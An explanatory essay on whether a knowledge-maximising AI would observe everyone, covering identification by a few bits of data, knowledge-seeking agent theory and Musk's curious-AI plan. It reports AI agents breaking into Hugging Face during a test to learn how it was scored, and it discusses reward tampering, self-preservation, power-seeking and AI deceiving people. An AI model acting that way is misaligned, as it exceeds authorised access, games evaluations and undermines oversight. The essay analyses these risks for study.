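# Knowledge-maximising AI and pervasive observation through connected devices and mass surveillance

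## What does the worry about an all-knowing, all-seeing AI claim?

Phones, cameras, cars, watches and household appliances record much of what people do, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made those recordings much easier to search and interpret. Some writers infer that an AI system could observe almost everyone and know almost everything about them. Most of these writers have in mind pervasive observation, in which recording covers most people, in most places, most of the time, and a system can draw conclusions from the recordings. The terms "all-seeing" and "all-knowing" overstate that claim.

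The worry has two versions. In one, the AI's own goal is knowledge, and it observes people because they are part of the world it studies. In the other, a government or company builds the system to watch people. Public discussion often fails to separate the two. *Nowhere to Hide*, an essay from the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, warns of "omnipresent and omniscient data-capture" where AI meets the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), but does not say who would capture the data. In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Müller (2025) lists specific sources, starting with the records Google can tie to one user's account and adding government sources, microphones and cameras in homes and streets, and what private people record of each other. He concludes that "we are already pretty close to a total surveillance situation".

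### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Sensors record most of life.
2. One system can reach the records.
3. That system can interpret them, which means turning pictures, sounds and log entries into facts about particular people.
4. The system, or whoever runs it, wants to do so.
5. Harm follows.

The conclusion needs all five, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Recording can be too brief to matter. Clarke (2022), in *Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence to Surveillance*, contrasts a protest filmed once, with the video deleted after 48 hours, with long and repeated observation of the same person's movements and telephone traffic. An observer may also lack access to what is recorded. Müller's total is less alarming than it looks because he adds up sources that no single observer necessarily holds. As long as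 the doorbell company, the telephone network and the tax office keep separate databases, a great deal can be recorded without any one observer knowing very much.

iBorderCtrl, a research project funded by the European Union, tried to detect lies at borders by interpreting travellers' facial expressions. Critics called the science behind it bogus. Clarke reports that the project ended in 2019, apparently without success, though the public never saw the evidence. He advises scepticism about claims for AI in surveillance generally, because much of what is known comes from press releases and some vendors use the label "AI" for products that contain none.

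The last step need not follow from the one before it. In neonatal intensive care, for example, monitors track a premature baby's heart, brain, breathing and blood almost continuously. For years hospitals threw nearly all of that data away because they used it only for alarms. Then, as Müller recounts, researchers analysed the full stream and found early signs of life-threatening conditions before any symptoms appeared. Doctors now look for those signs in real time. Few people are observed more closely than these babies, and more of them survive as a result.

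Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps support each other. A government that badly wants to watch its citizens will buy more cameras and force open more databases, so motive makes recording and access more likely. Smaller harms do not require every step. People who merely suspect covert surveillance may already keep quiet about politics, whether or not any machine can make sense of the recordings.

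### Who wants the knowledge

The two versions share their sensors, their databases and most of their software. They part over motive.

A *knowledge-maximising AI* is an AI system whose final goal is to learn as much as possible, rather than to use what it learns for something else. Theorists study it through a formal model called the knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses the actions from which it expects to learn the most about its environment. Saying that such a system "wants" knowledge means only that it chooses actions in this way, and it need not feel curiosity to do so.

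The other version of the worry is about surveillance in the ordinary sense. Clarke defines surveillance as the more or less systematic monitoring of what people do, communicate or experience, including monitoring places and objects where that helps to monitor people. He suggests that anyone who meets such a system ask what it observes, for whom, by whom, why, how, where and when. These questions are useful because people can learn hardly any of the answers by looking at a camera on a wall. Clarke says surveillance may benefit the observed person, someone close to that person, an employer, or a third party who may be unknown. A knowledge-maximising AI would add a new case to that list, because it would watch on nobody's behalf.

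A city might have 5,000 street cameras, installed to time the traffic lights. If the police get access and use software to follow one suspect from camera to camera, footage without him is of no use to them, and they can stop once they have arrested him. A knowledge-maximising AI with the same feeds would have no suspect. It would value each view by how much it reduced its uncertainty, so it might give little attention to a clerk whose walk to work it could already predict, and much more to a street market or even to pigeons. It would have no natural stopping point while anything in the city remained unpredictable, and a blind spot between two cameras would be a reason to get a third.

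Surveillance by people and surveillance by a knowledge-maximising AI call for different remedies. A council can forbid the police to search camera footage, a judge can require a warrant, and an auditor can check who looked at what. These measures don't change the AI's goal, so its designers would have to change that goal or cut the AI off from the feeds. Taking down the cameras or wiping the recordings every night works against both kinds of surveillance.

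### Sensors and metadata

A sensor turns something physical, such as light, sound, movement, temperature or position, into a signal that a machine can store. The Internet of Things puts sensors into objects that people buy for other reasons. Müller lists light bulbs, floors, doors and toys, and Clarke adds electricity meters and motor vehicles that stream personal data to companies. The amount of data is a poor guide to how closely anyone is observed. Müller cites a figure of 520 gigabytes a day for each of the 20 sensors on one wind turbine. That adds up to more than ten terabytes a day, and almost none of it is about people.

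Small records can reveal more than they seem to. *Metadata* is data about a record or message other than its content. For a telephone call, it includes the two numbers, the time, the length and the place, but not the words. Missing metadata can also be informative, since a phone that stops transmitting every Thursday evening leaves a pattern. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's example of someone who comments on a news story about their home town, tweets a recipe from a cooking site and joins a conversation on a friend's blog. Very probably no one else on Earth visited those three pages at roughly those times, so the visits could identify the person without anyone reading what they wrote.

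### Thirty-three bits

Given some assumptions, one can calculate exactly how little information it takes to identify one person. Information is measured in *bits*. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so a fact that is true of half of all people supplies one bit and a fact that is true of a quarter supplies two. In general, according to EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population supplies −log₂ *p* bits.

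The world has about 8.3 billion people, and log₂ of 8.3 billion is 32.95, so 33 yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any one of them if each question split the remaining candidates evenly. Ten answers would leave about 8 million people, 20 would leave about 7,900, and 33 would leave one.

Identifying one person among everyone alive in 2007 required 32.6 bits of information, and a few everyday facts can supply that much. A birthday without the year is shared by about one person in 365, so it supplies 8.51 bits. A postcode supplies more bits if fewer people live in it. Using 2007 populations, EFF calculates 18.21 bits for the American ZIP code 90210, in Beverly Hills, which had 21,733 residents, and 23.81 bits for 40203, in Louisville, which had 452. Knowing that someone lives in 40203 and was born on 2 January therefore supplies 32.32 bits. Knowing their sex adds one more, for a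 total of 33.32, which is more than the 32.6 required.

Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a lower figure for a ZIP code, 13.8 bits, because he measures against the population of the United States alone. (Knowing that a person lives in the country is worth about four and a half bits.) He puts a full date of birth at 14.9 bits. Date of birth, ZIP code and sex together then give 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28 to 29 needed to single out one American.

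Such sums are easy to misuse, most obviously by counting the same information twice. The sum should include only what each new fact adds to what the observer already knows. An observer who knows someone's birthday learns nothing from their star sign. If the observer knows only that the person was born in December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits, rather than the 3.58 bits the sign would provide by itself.

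A subtler difficulty is that people are not spread evenly over the possible answers. If half of humanity shared one value for some fact and everybody else had a unique value, the fact would carry 17 bits of information on average, far below 33. Yet it would identify half the species perfectly and the other half not at all. An evenly spread fact worth 17 bits would leave every person in a group of about 65,000 with the same value. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, calculated the share of people whom an observer would identify correctly, counting someone who shares their details with three others as a one-in-four chance. With an average of 40 bits per person, well over the supposed threshold, that share for the whole world ranges from 45 to 99 per cent, depending on how many people share the common values. They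 also tested a rule based only on average bits against 400 datasets. Its typical error was 18.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for their own model.

An observer who has 33 bits of information about someone, but no complete register of the population, knows that probably only one person fits and may still have no idea who it is. Hayes (2014), in *Uniquely Me!*, cites Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University, who points out that nobody can prove a combination of traits is unique without a register that lists those traits for everyone, and that such registers hardly ever exist.

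The 33-bit figure had become a political slogan by 2011, when Representative Jackie Speier used it against online trackers that described their data as anonymous. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, replied that the number was becoming one of the most misused "facts" in the privacy debate, because people cited it to argue that virtually all information is personally identifiable. The objection is right about the slogan, since a single fact worth three bits identifies nobody. It has less force against sensor records, which rarely consist of a single fact. The retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* deals with browsing and location histories that hold hundreds or thousands of observations per person, so an observer can still have plenty of identifying information even if most of the bits overlap.

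Thirty-three bits of information are enough to identify a person, so it is plausible that records from different devices could be matched to the same person. This gives no support to the idea that the matched records would contain everything worth knowing about them.

### Harari's Internet-of-All-Things

An early and widely read statement of the larger idea is *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016), a book on the future of humanity by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It describes an ideology Harari calls Dataism, whose followers judge the value of anything by what it contributes to data processing and want to connect every object and organism. *More Than Human*, a review of the book in The American Scholar, quotes a passage that includes human bodies, cars, refrigerators, "chickens in their coops, and trees in the jungle", all joined to an "Internet-of-All-Things". *Harari and Kaku* (Araki,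 2020) reproduces further passages that compare the network to God ("It will be everywhere and will control everything") and describe it spreading from Earth to the galaxy, with humans merging into it and Homo sapiens vanishing.

Harari is mostly describing Dataism here, not endorsing it. He presents the disappearance of Homo sapiens as a Dataist's view of the purpose of history. He doubts the premises himself, because nobody can explain how a flow of data gives rise to consciousness and organisms may turn out not to be algorithms, but he adds that Dataism could conquer the world even if it is false. Near the end, he asks readers to treat all the book's scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies".

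Harari's actual predictions were more modest and nearer-term. In a talk the Carnegie Council published as *Homo Deus* (2017), he said that an e-reader connected to sensors on or inside the body that track the reader's blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity would probably be possible in five to ten years, or between 2022 and 2027. In an interview with Noema, *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he expected people to wear such sensors "very soon" and to give up their privacy willingly in exchange for medical care, saying that "health will win". He expected that "Facebook, the Chinese government or whomever" would do the monitoring.

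That "whomever" leaves out the question of access. Harari explains at length why sensors would spread and why people would consent to them, but says much less about how one system would come to hold all the results. His Internet-of-All-Things resembles a knowledge-maximising AI in treating the flow of information as an end in itself, but human believers hold that value and do the connecting. The surveillance he presented as already happening fits only the version of the worry in which people watch people. He told the Carnegie Council audience that Israeli algorithms in the occupied territories learn a man's daily walk to his olive grove and raise an alert when he does something else.

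Some readers do not accept Harari's disclaimer that he is not prophesying. Publishers Weekly's review of *Homo Deus* observes that he says he offers only possibilities and then "builds a strong case for a very specific outcome", and Araki treats the merger with the network as simply a prediction. The book's tone invites that reading. Still, the all-embracing network is the part for which Harari claimed least, and anyone who cites him as having forecast it is attributing to him the view of the Dataists he describes.

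## Why would an AI seek ever more information?

An AI system with access to cameras and databases would still need a reason to use them, and theorists have proposed two. The system might have knowledge as its final goal, or it might have some other goal, such as running a railway, and gather information because it helps achieve that goal. The two motives lead to different behaviour, especially in when the system would stop gathering information.

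### Knowledge as the final goal

In most formal models of an intelligent agent, the agent acts at each step, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to maximise its total reward over time. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeker, works this way. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI depends on a kind of teacher, because somebody has to give out the rewards. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its goal is to explore its world completely and as efficiently as it can.

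Orseau gave a further reason in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. A reward-seeker that gains control of its own reward signal can set it to the maximum and ignore everything else, like the laboratory rats that scientists allowed to stimulate their own brains. Orseau argues that an agent cannot fake knowledge in this way. If it plants a message for itself, it already knows what the message says and learns nothing by reading it. He thinks knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

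A surveillance system rewarded for each entry in its files on citizens could invent entries, but a knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from doing so and would have to collect real observations. This protection is incomplete. The usual model places the agent's memory outside the world, where nothing can tamper with it, but a real program runs on a computer inside the world, and Orseau says it would find changes to its own memory hard to detect.

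To state the goal exactly, suppose the agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how its environment works. It gives each one a weight, which is the probability that the hypothesis is true. After each observation it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the others. The *entropy* of the weights measures how uncertain the agent is:

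H(*w*) = −Σ *w*(*ν*) log₂ *w*(*ν*)

Here *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is one hypothesis, *w*(*ν*) is its weight, and Σ means adding over all hypotheses. The entropy is one bit for two equally likely hypotheses and three bits for eight equally likely ones. It is zero when the agent is certain that one hypothesis is true.

The *expected information gain* from an action *a* is the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall:

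*G*(*a*) = Σ *ξ*(*e* | *a*) × [H(*w*) − H(*w* | *a*, *e*)]

This sum runs over every observation *e* that might follow action *a*. The agent calculates the probability of each observation, *ξ*(*e* | *a*), by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses according to their weights. H(*w*) is the current entropy, and H(*w* | *a*, *e*) is the entropy that would remain after the agent took action *a* and saw *e*.

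*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that maximises this quantity. The agent plans over whole sequences of actions, so it would accept a walk that taught it little in order to reach a library.

A single observation can leave the agent less certain than before, for instance when a new witness contradicts an old one, but the average change in certainty over all possible observations is never negative. Once the designer has fixed the hypotheses and their starting weights, the amount of knowledge is an objective quantity that does not depend on anyone's tastes. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on these agents, gives this as one reason to study them. The designer's choice of hypotheses and weights still greatly affects what the agent looks for.

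### Noise and information

Orseau's 2011 agent used a simpler measure. It sought surprise, meaning observations it had given a low probability. This works in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result, because the agent can be surprised only by what it has yet to learn. It fails badly in a world with real randomness. Orseau told MIRI that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, since it could never predict the next pattern of dots.

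*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains the failure by separating two causes of unpredictability. One is uncertainty, when the agent does not know which hypothesis is true. The other is noise, when even the true hypothesis gives only probabilities. An entropy-seeking agent, such as the one from 2011, values both, whereas an agent that seeks information gain values an observation only if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart.

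Suppose a warehouse is either occupied or empty, and the agent assigns each a probability of 50 per cent. Its uncertainty is one bit. A camera reports whether the warehouse is occupied, and its reports are right 90 per cent of the time. After one report, the agent assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the reported state. Its uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so it has gained 0.53 bits of information.

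The agent now gets a second camera, equally accurate, whose errors are independent of the first's. The two cameras agree 82 per cent of the time, and the agent is then almost 99 per cent sure. They disagree the other 18 per cent of the time, and the agent returns to its original one bit of uncertainty. Averaged over both cases, the second camera adds 0.21 bits. A coin flip adds none, because its result is unrelated to the warehouse and the agent already knows that the coin is fair.

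| Observation | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First camera | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Second camera | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Third camera | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Flip of a fair coin | 1.00 | 0 |
| Roll of a fair die | 2.58 | 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent values the amounts in the middle column. It would choose flipping the coin over consulting the second camera, and rolling the die over everything else on the list. Because the die never becomes predictable, the agent would keep rolling it. An agent that seeks information gain would ignore the coin and the die and use the cameras.

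Each extra camera adds less information than the one before. A fourth would add 0.06 bits, and the total can never exceed the one bit of uncertainty the agent started with. But any camera that is right more often than chance still adds some information, because a little doubt always remains. An agent that cares only about knowledge would therefore still prefer adding a tenth camera to stopping at nine.

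The agent would usually learn more by looking elsewhere. A first camera on another warehouse brings 0.53 bits, so an agent with a limited number of cameras would cover many places once before covering one place many times. Orseau told MIRI that the 2013 agent would probably behave similarly, leaving a source of information for a while, exploring elsewhere and coming back later. He said it was "not a monomaniac agent". If the agent is studying people, this preference for breadth leads towards pervasive observation more directly than an obsession with any one person would.

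The agent also has to find out what is noise. Suppose it does not know whether a coin is fair and starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The first flip then gives it 0.28 bits of information about the bias, and later flips give it less as its estimate improves. A knowledge-maximising AI would likewise lose interest in a street market once it had learned the crowd's habits, even if it still could not predict where each shopper would stop. Nobody knows how much of human behaviour would turn out to be noise of this kind, so nobody can say when the agent would lose interest in watching people.

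### What the theorems say

The 2013 agent provably learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which reward-seekers often cannot do. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that an ideal learner following a fixed way of acting learns how much reward that brings, but generally not what would have happened had it acted otherwise. Similarly, someone who always takes the same road to work learns about that road but not the others.

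An agent may have to act to learn some things, because two hypotheses can predict the same observations if it only watches but different results if it intervenes. An agent that maximises information gain will intervene when it expects to learn more that way than by watching. For example, if its hypotheses concerned how people react to a false rumour or a closed bridge, the most informative test would sometimes be to start the rumour or close the bridge.

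Orseau and colleagues also prove that the agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, which are situations where nothing it does makes any further difference to what it observes. Orseau explains that the agent places no value on reaching a trap, even though it could then predict every future observation perfectly. It gets its value from *becoming* less uncertain, and in the trap it would learn nothing more.

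By the same logic, the agent has a reason to keep its sensors working and to avoid destruction. The theorem covers only the agent's safety, however, not the safety of the people it observes. It also does not identify the traps. In an online introduction to these models, Aslanides notes that an agent will have trouble learning and performing well if it does not know beforehand which actions lead to traps.

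In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. To meet this guarantee, an agent must keep testing everything in case something better turns up. Unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, it will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach any state in which it could be destroyed. The proof concerns agents that explore for the sake of reward, so it does not apply to a pure knowledge-seeker, despite the title's mention of curiosity.

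Cohen and colleagues note that an agent with finite initial uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information, whether it seeks reward or knowledge. A pure knowledge-seeker that starts with 40 bits of uncertainty, for example, can expect to gain at most 40 bits in its whole existence. (An agent with infinitely many hypotheses can have infinite uncertainty, and then this limit disappears.) The paper describes two reward-seekers that explore as a knowledge-seeking agent would whenever they expect to learn enough, and both explore less and less over time. When the gains become tiny, a reward-seeker goes back to collecting reward, but a pure knowledge-seeker continues to pursue them because it has no other goal.

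### From ideal agents to trained systems

The ideal agent considers every hypothesis that a program could express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer could run it, because no computer can work out those weights exactly. Leike and Hutter studied how closely a real machine could approximate this agent if the agent planned only for a limited lifetime. They proved that a program can approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker by producing better and better answers, though nobody could tell whether the current answer was good yet. They suspect that the perfectly optimal agent cannot be approximated even in this way.

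Aslanides and colleagues ran small versions of several such agents in grid mazes where one tile dispensed a reward at random. They could not list every possible maze, because even a six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion, so they gave the agents simpler sets of hypotheses.

In one set, the agent knew the whole layout and was unsure only where the paying tile was. Once the entropy-seeking agents found it, they stayed there, because its random payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. The information-seeking agent had by then learned everything its hypotheses allowed it to be unsure about, and wandered at random. In the other set, the agent was also unsure about the layout, and the information-seeking agent explored far more than the others. In one run it came across the paying tile early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the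 maze by step 440. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, as it refined its estimates for each.

The same agent therefore stopped seeking information in one experiment and continued in the other, and the only difference was the set of hypotheses it started with. A traffic system built this way, with hypotheses about queues and junctions but none about drivers, would not try to find out who was driving. The worry about knowledge-maximising AI applies to a system whose hypotheses also cover people's private lives.

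Trained neural networks cannot compute information gain over all their possible beliefs, so engineers use substitutes. A common one rewards the system for prediction errors, on the theory that a wrong prediction shows there is something left to learn. Deepak Pathak and colleagues did this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Their agent completed about 30 per cent of the first level of the video game Super Mario Bros. with no reward for making progress.

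*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by Yuri Burda and colleagues, tested similar rewards in 54 environments, most of them video games. The agents often scored well in the games even though the scores were never part of their reward. One reason is that a character who dies goes back to the start, which the agent has already seen many times, so curiosity alone taught the agents to stay alive. When Burda's team put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, the agent learned to find its way through the maze much more slowly. Orseau had predicted almost exactly this weakness and its cause, which is that an agent seeking prediction errors also seeks out noise.

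Later rewards reduced the problem. One of them helped an agent beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which players must explore many rooms before they earn anything. Engineers have mostly used curiosity this way, as a temporary aid to get a system to the point where it can learn a task. These experiments make it plausible that training can produce behaviour that looks like curiosity, including a tendency to keep exploring. None of them produced a system with the goal of understanding the world at large, which is the kind of AI that Elon Musk has said he hopes to build.

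### Knowledge as a means

An AI can have reason to collect information even if it does not value knowledge for itself. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent, where *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards.

The proof compares two plans. In one, the agent picks its best action now. In the other, it makes an observation first and then picks the best action in the light of what it has seen. The *value of information* is the difference:

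*V* = Σ *P*(*e*) × max *U*(*a* | *e*) − max *U*(*a*)

*P*(*e*) is the probability of observation *e*, and the sum again runs over everything the agent might see. *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* without looking, and *U*(*a* | *e*) is its expected utility after seeing *e*. "Max" means that the agent takes the best action available. An agent that looks can always ignore what it sees and act as it would have anyway, so looking cannot make it worse off on average, and makes it better off on average if at least one possible observation would make a different action better.

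The proof makes no mention of what the agent wants, so it covers an agent that wants to cure malaria as well as one that wants to count blades of grass. It does rely on several assumptions:

- Observing costs nothing, in money, time or missed opportunities.
- The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, always takes the best action, and expects to go on doing so. Someone who knows that they misread medical statistics may be right to leave them alone.
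- Looking changes nothing except what the agent believes. This often fails where other people are involved, since a person whom others catch reading their letters learns something but loses their trust.
- The agent has no preference for ignorance as such. Readers of detective novels do.

Suppose an ambulance driver must choose between two routes, one of which is blocked, and has no time to turn round. A driver who guesses gets through half the time. A traffic camera that is right 90 per cent of the time raises the driver's chance of getting through from 0.5 to 0.9. If getting through counts as 1 and failing as 0, the camera's report is worth up to 0.4.

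A second camera with independent errors would add nothing at all. If it agrees with the first, the driver takes the route they both recommend. If it disagrees, the driver is back to a guess. The chance of getting through is 0.81 plus half of 0.18, which is 0.9 again. Yet the second camera provides the same 0.21 bits as it did at the warehouse. A knowledge-seeking agent would look at it, and the ambulance driver should not pay a penny for it unless a third camera is available to settle disagreements. (All three together would raise the chance to 0.972.)

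An agent that uses information as a means therefore stops observing when it expects to lose more than it gains by continuing. If each report takes 0.1 off the ambulance driver's payoff, the driver should get one report and no more. The chance of getting through is then 0.9, so even perfect knowledge could add only another 0.1, and a second report would take away that much.

But the rule guarantees restraint only when observing is expensive compared with what is at stake. If a report costs a ten-thousandth of the prize, it makes sense to buy several. Sensors that are already in place cost little to consult, and some goals are so large that small improvements are worth a great deal. An AI system in charge of stopping epidemics could use the location of everyone in the country. It might collect almost as much as a system designed to maximise knowledge, though it would have no use for what people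 were reading unless that helped to predict infections.

### Would almost any goal call for data?

Some theorists argue that very different goals call for many of the same means. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls these means *convergent instrumental goals*, an idea from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Improving itself, staying in existence and keeping its goals unchanged would each usually help an agent do whatever it is trying to do. The review also describes Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, we should not expect an intelligent system to conclude on its own that watching people is pointless.

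Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists personal data as such, so the argument needs extra steps to reach surveillance. People can help or hinder most large projects. Observing them helps a system predict what they will do, which makes it easier to plan around them or persuade them. A system with a large project therefore has a reason to observe people, whatever the project is.

Only a large goal, with a wide scope and a long horizon, would make it worthwhile for an AI to know about almost everyone. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" and adds that the coffee-fetcher needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. Its need for data is limited in the same way. A machine sent for coffee needs to know which café is open and perhaps how long the queue is, but not the barista's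 medical history.

Attempts to make the convergence claim exact usually begin with an agent whose goals are random, because an AI's actual goals are unknown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines such an agent as one that maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. A convergent instrumental goal is then something that a random agent is likely to choose over the alternative. Alexander Turner and colleagues used a similar method to prove that, in a wide class of environments, the best policies for random rewards tend to lead the agent towards states with more power.

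The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the same idea in "Instrumental Divergence" and found much less convergence than Bostrom had. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he concludes that one cannot show that an AI system would seek power in any worrying sense without more substantial assumptions about what the system is like and what motivates it. Gallow does find that even agents with random desires lean towards preserving those desires, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", a phrase quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026). He regards these tendencies as biases that make such an agent somewhat more likely to choose one way than the other, but don't guarantee that it will.

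This criticism may apply less to information than to money or weapons. Good's proof holds for every utility function, so it doesn't depend on how many randomly drawn goals favour looking. Looking before acting is also an obvious way to leave less to chance. However, the proof shows only that free information has a value of *at least* zero. For most goals, most facts about other people have a value of exactly zero because they would not change any decision. Access is also rarely free. A system that breaks into a hospital's records uses up time and risks discovery, and its operators may shut it down. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect an ambitious AI to collect information relevant to its plans. To conclude that it would collect everything about everyone, one must also assume either that its plans depend on nearly everyone or that collecting indiscriminately takes fewer resources than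 working out what to leave alone.

The second assumption is more realistic. An agent often has to read a record to tell whether it matters. Storage is cheap, and a fact useless today may affect a decision next year. Human organisations keep data for this reason, even when nobody in them wants to know everything.

Another objection is that the argument may presuppose the wrong kind of mind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that stories of instrumental convergence picture an agent as a single optimiser, with one overriding goal that settles all the others. Evolved creatures have no single utility function. Hunger, fear, fatigue and affection regularly interrupt a person's curiosity, and an AI with many competing aims might also never pursue any of them to the extreme. This is reassuring only to the extent that AI systems turn out to resemble animals in this respect, and the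 way people train them does not guarantee that they will. Designers could try to build in competing aims, for instance by making observation set back the system's other aims.

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about what information current AI systems seek without being asked. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

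That is a case of information as a means. The agents sought information about a piece of scoring software, not about people, because it would help them pass, and to get it they went well beyond what anyone had authorised. METR did not have a complete record of what they did, and one incident cannot show how AI systems behave in general. But the incident is evidence that a system can break into somebody else's computers without being curious about the world.

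## Would an AI that values knowledge above all spare people?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, hopes instead to build an AI that is curious about everything, and he expects its curiosity to keep people safe. If he is right, a knowledge-maximising AI might observe everyone, but it would also have a reason to keep them alive.

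### Musk's argument

Musk explained the idea in a 2023 Twitter discussion, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

1. The AI's goal is to understand the universe.
2. A universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without.
3. So the AI will keep humanity.

Musk supported the second premise by saying that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

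The conclusion needs more than these two premises. Humanity must be interesting by the AI's measure, which may differ from ours. Keeping humanity must also be more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same resources, and must remain so. Even then, "keeping humanity" could mean leaving eight billion people free or holding a few hundred in a laboratory.

In February 2026, Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity was heading, and so would want humanity to continue. He did not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and he called his predictions "only probabilities". In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he said humanity's success could mean spreading superintelligence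 beyond Earth.

Later that month he gave an interview to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, Musk says that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. He says it would probably treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking out a boundary and watching from a distance. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

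In December Musk gave Tablet magazine another reason for an AI to keep people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports his suggestion that humans, who have proved resilient on Earth, could be a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be fragile. This reason doesn't depend on curiosity, and it would no longer apply once an AI had good grounds to trust its own reliability.

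### Could anyone build such an AI?

Alexander doubts that anyone could give an AI this goal. Trainers reward behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A system that explores jungles and icy moons to its trainers' satisfaction might actually have the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, where he says the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

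In theory, an agent that maximises information gain would avoid both mistakes. If it wiped out humanity, it could predict what it would see in the empty solar system and would learn almost nothing by looking. It would also ignore the random noise that Alexander fears might attract a badly specified curious AI more than people would. But nobody knows how to train a system to have exactly this goal, so his doubt still applies to any AI built with today's methods.

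Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think xAI's chatbot Grok has already illustrated the problem. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. We can infer little from an instruction to a chatbot about what a far more capable system would want, but in this case the company asked for truth-seeking and got something else.

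Musk replied to Patel that trying is better than not trying, and that engineers need tools to trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their source. He also expects physics to keep an AI truthful, since a rocket blows up if its designer is wrong about how rockets work. Patel objected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had good physicists too, and that an AI could be right about physics while lying to people about what it had done. This objection matters for surveillance because an AI can want accurate beliefs about people without needing to be honest with them about itself.

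### More interesting than what?

Hardly anyone disputes that people are more interesting than rocks, but Patel asked whether people are also more interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that getting rid of humanity would make room for only a few more robots, all identical, and would lose the information associated with humanity. But Zvi points out that an AI that found identical robots dull could make them different from one another.

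Musk's argument is stronger on what an AI would give up by sparing people. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could use the whole solar system would lose very little by leaving the planet alone. It would also keep the only known technological civilisation to study, one that feeds and repairs itself without the AI's help. The argument is weaker for an AI still confined to Earth, where people occupy the land, run the power stations and can switch it off.

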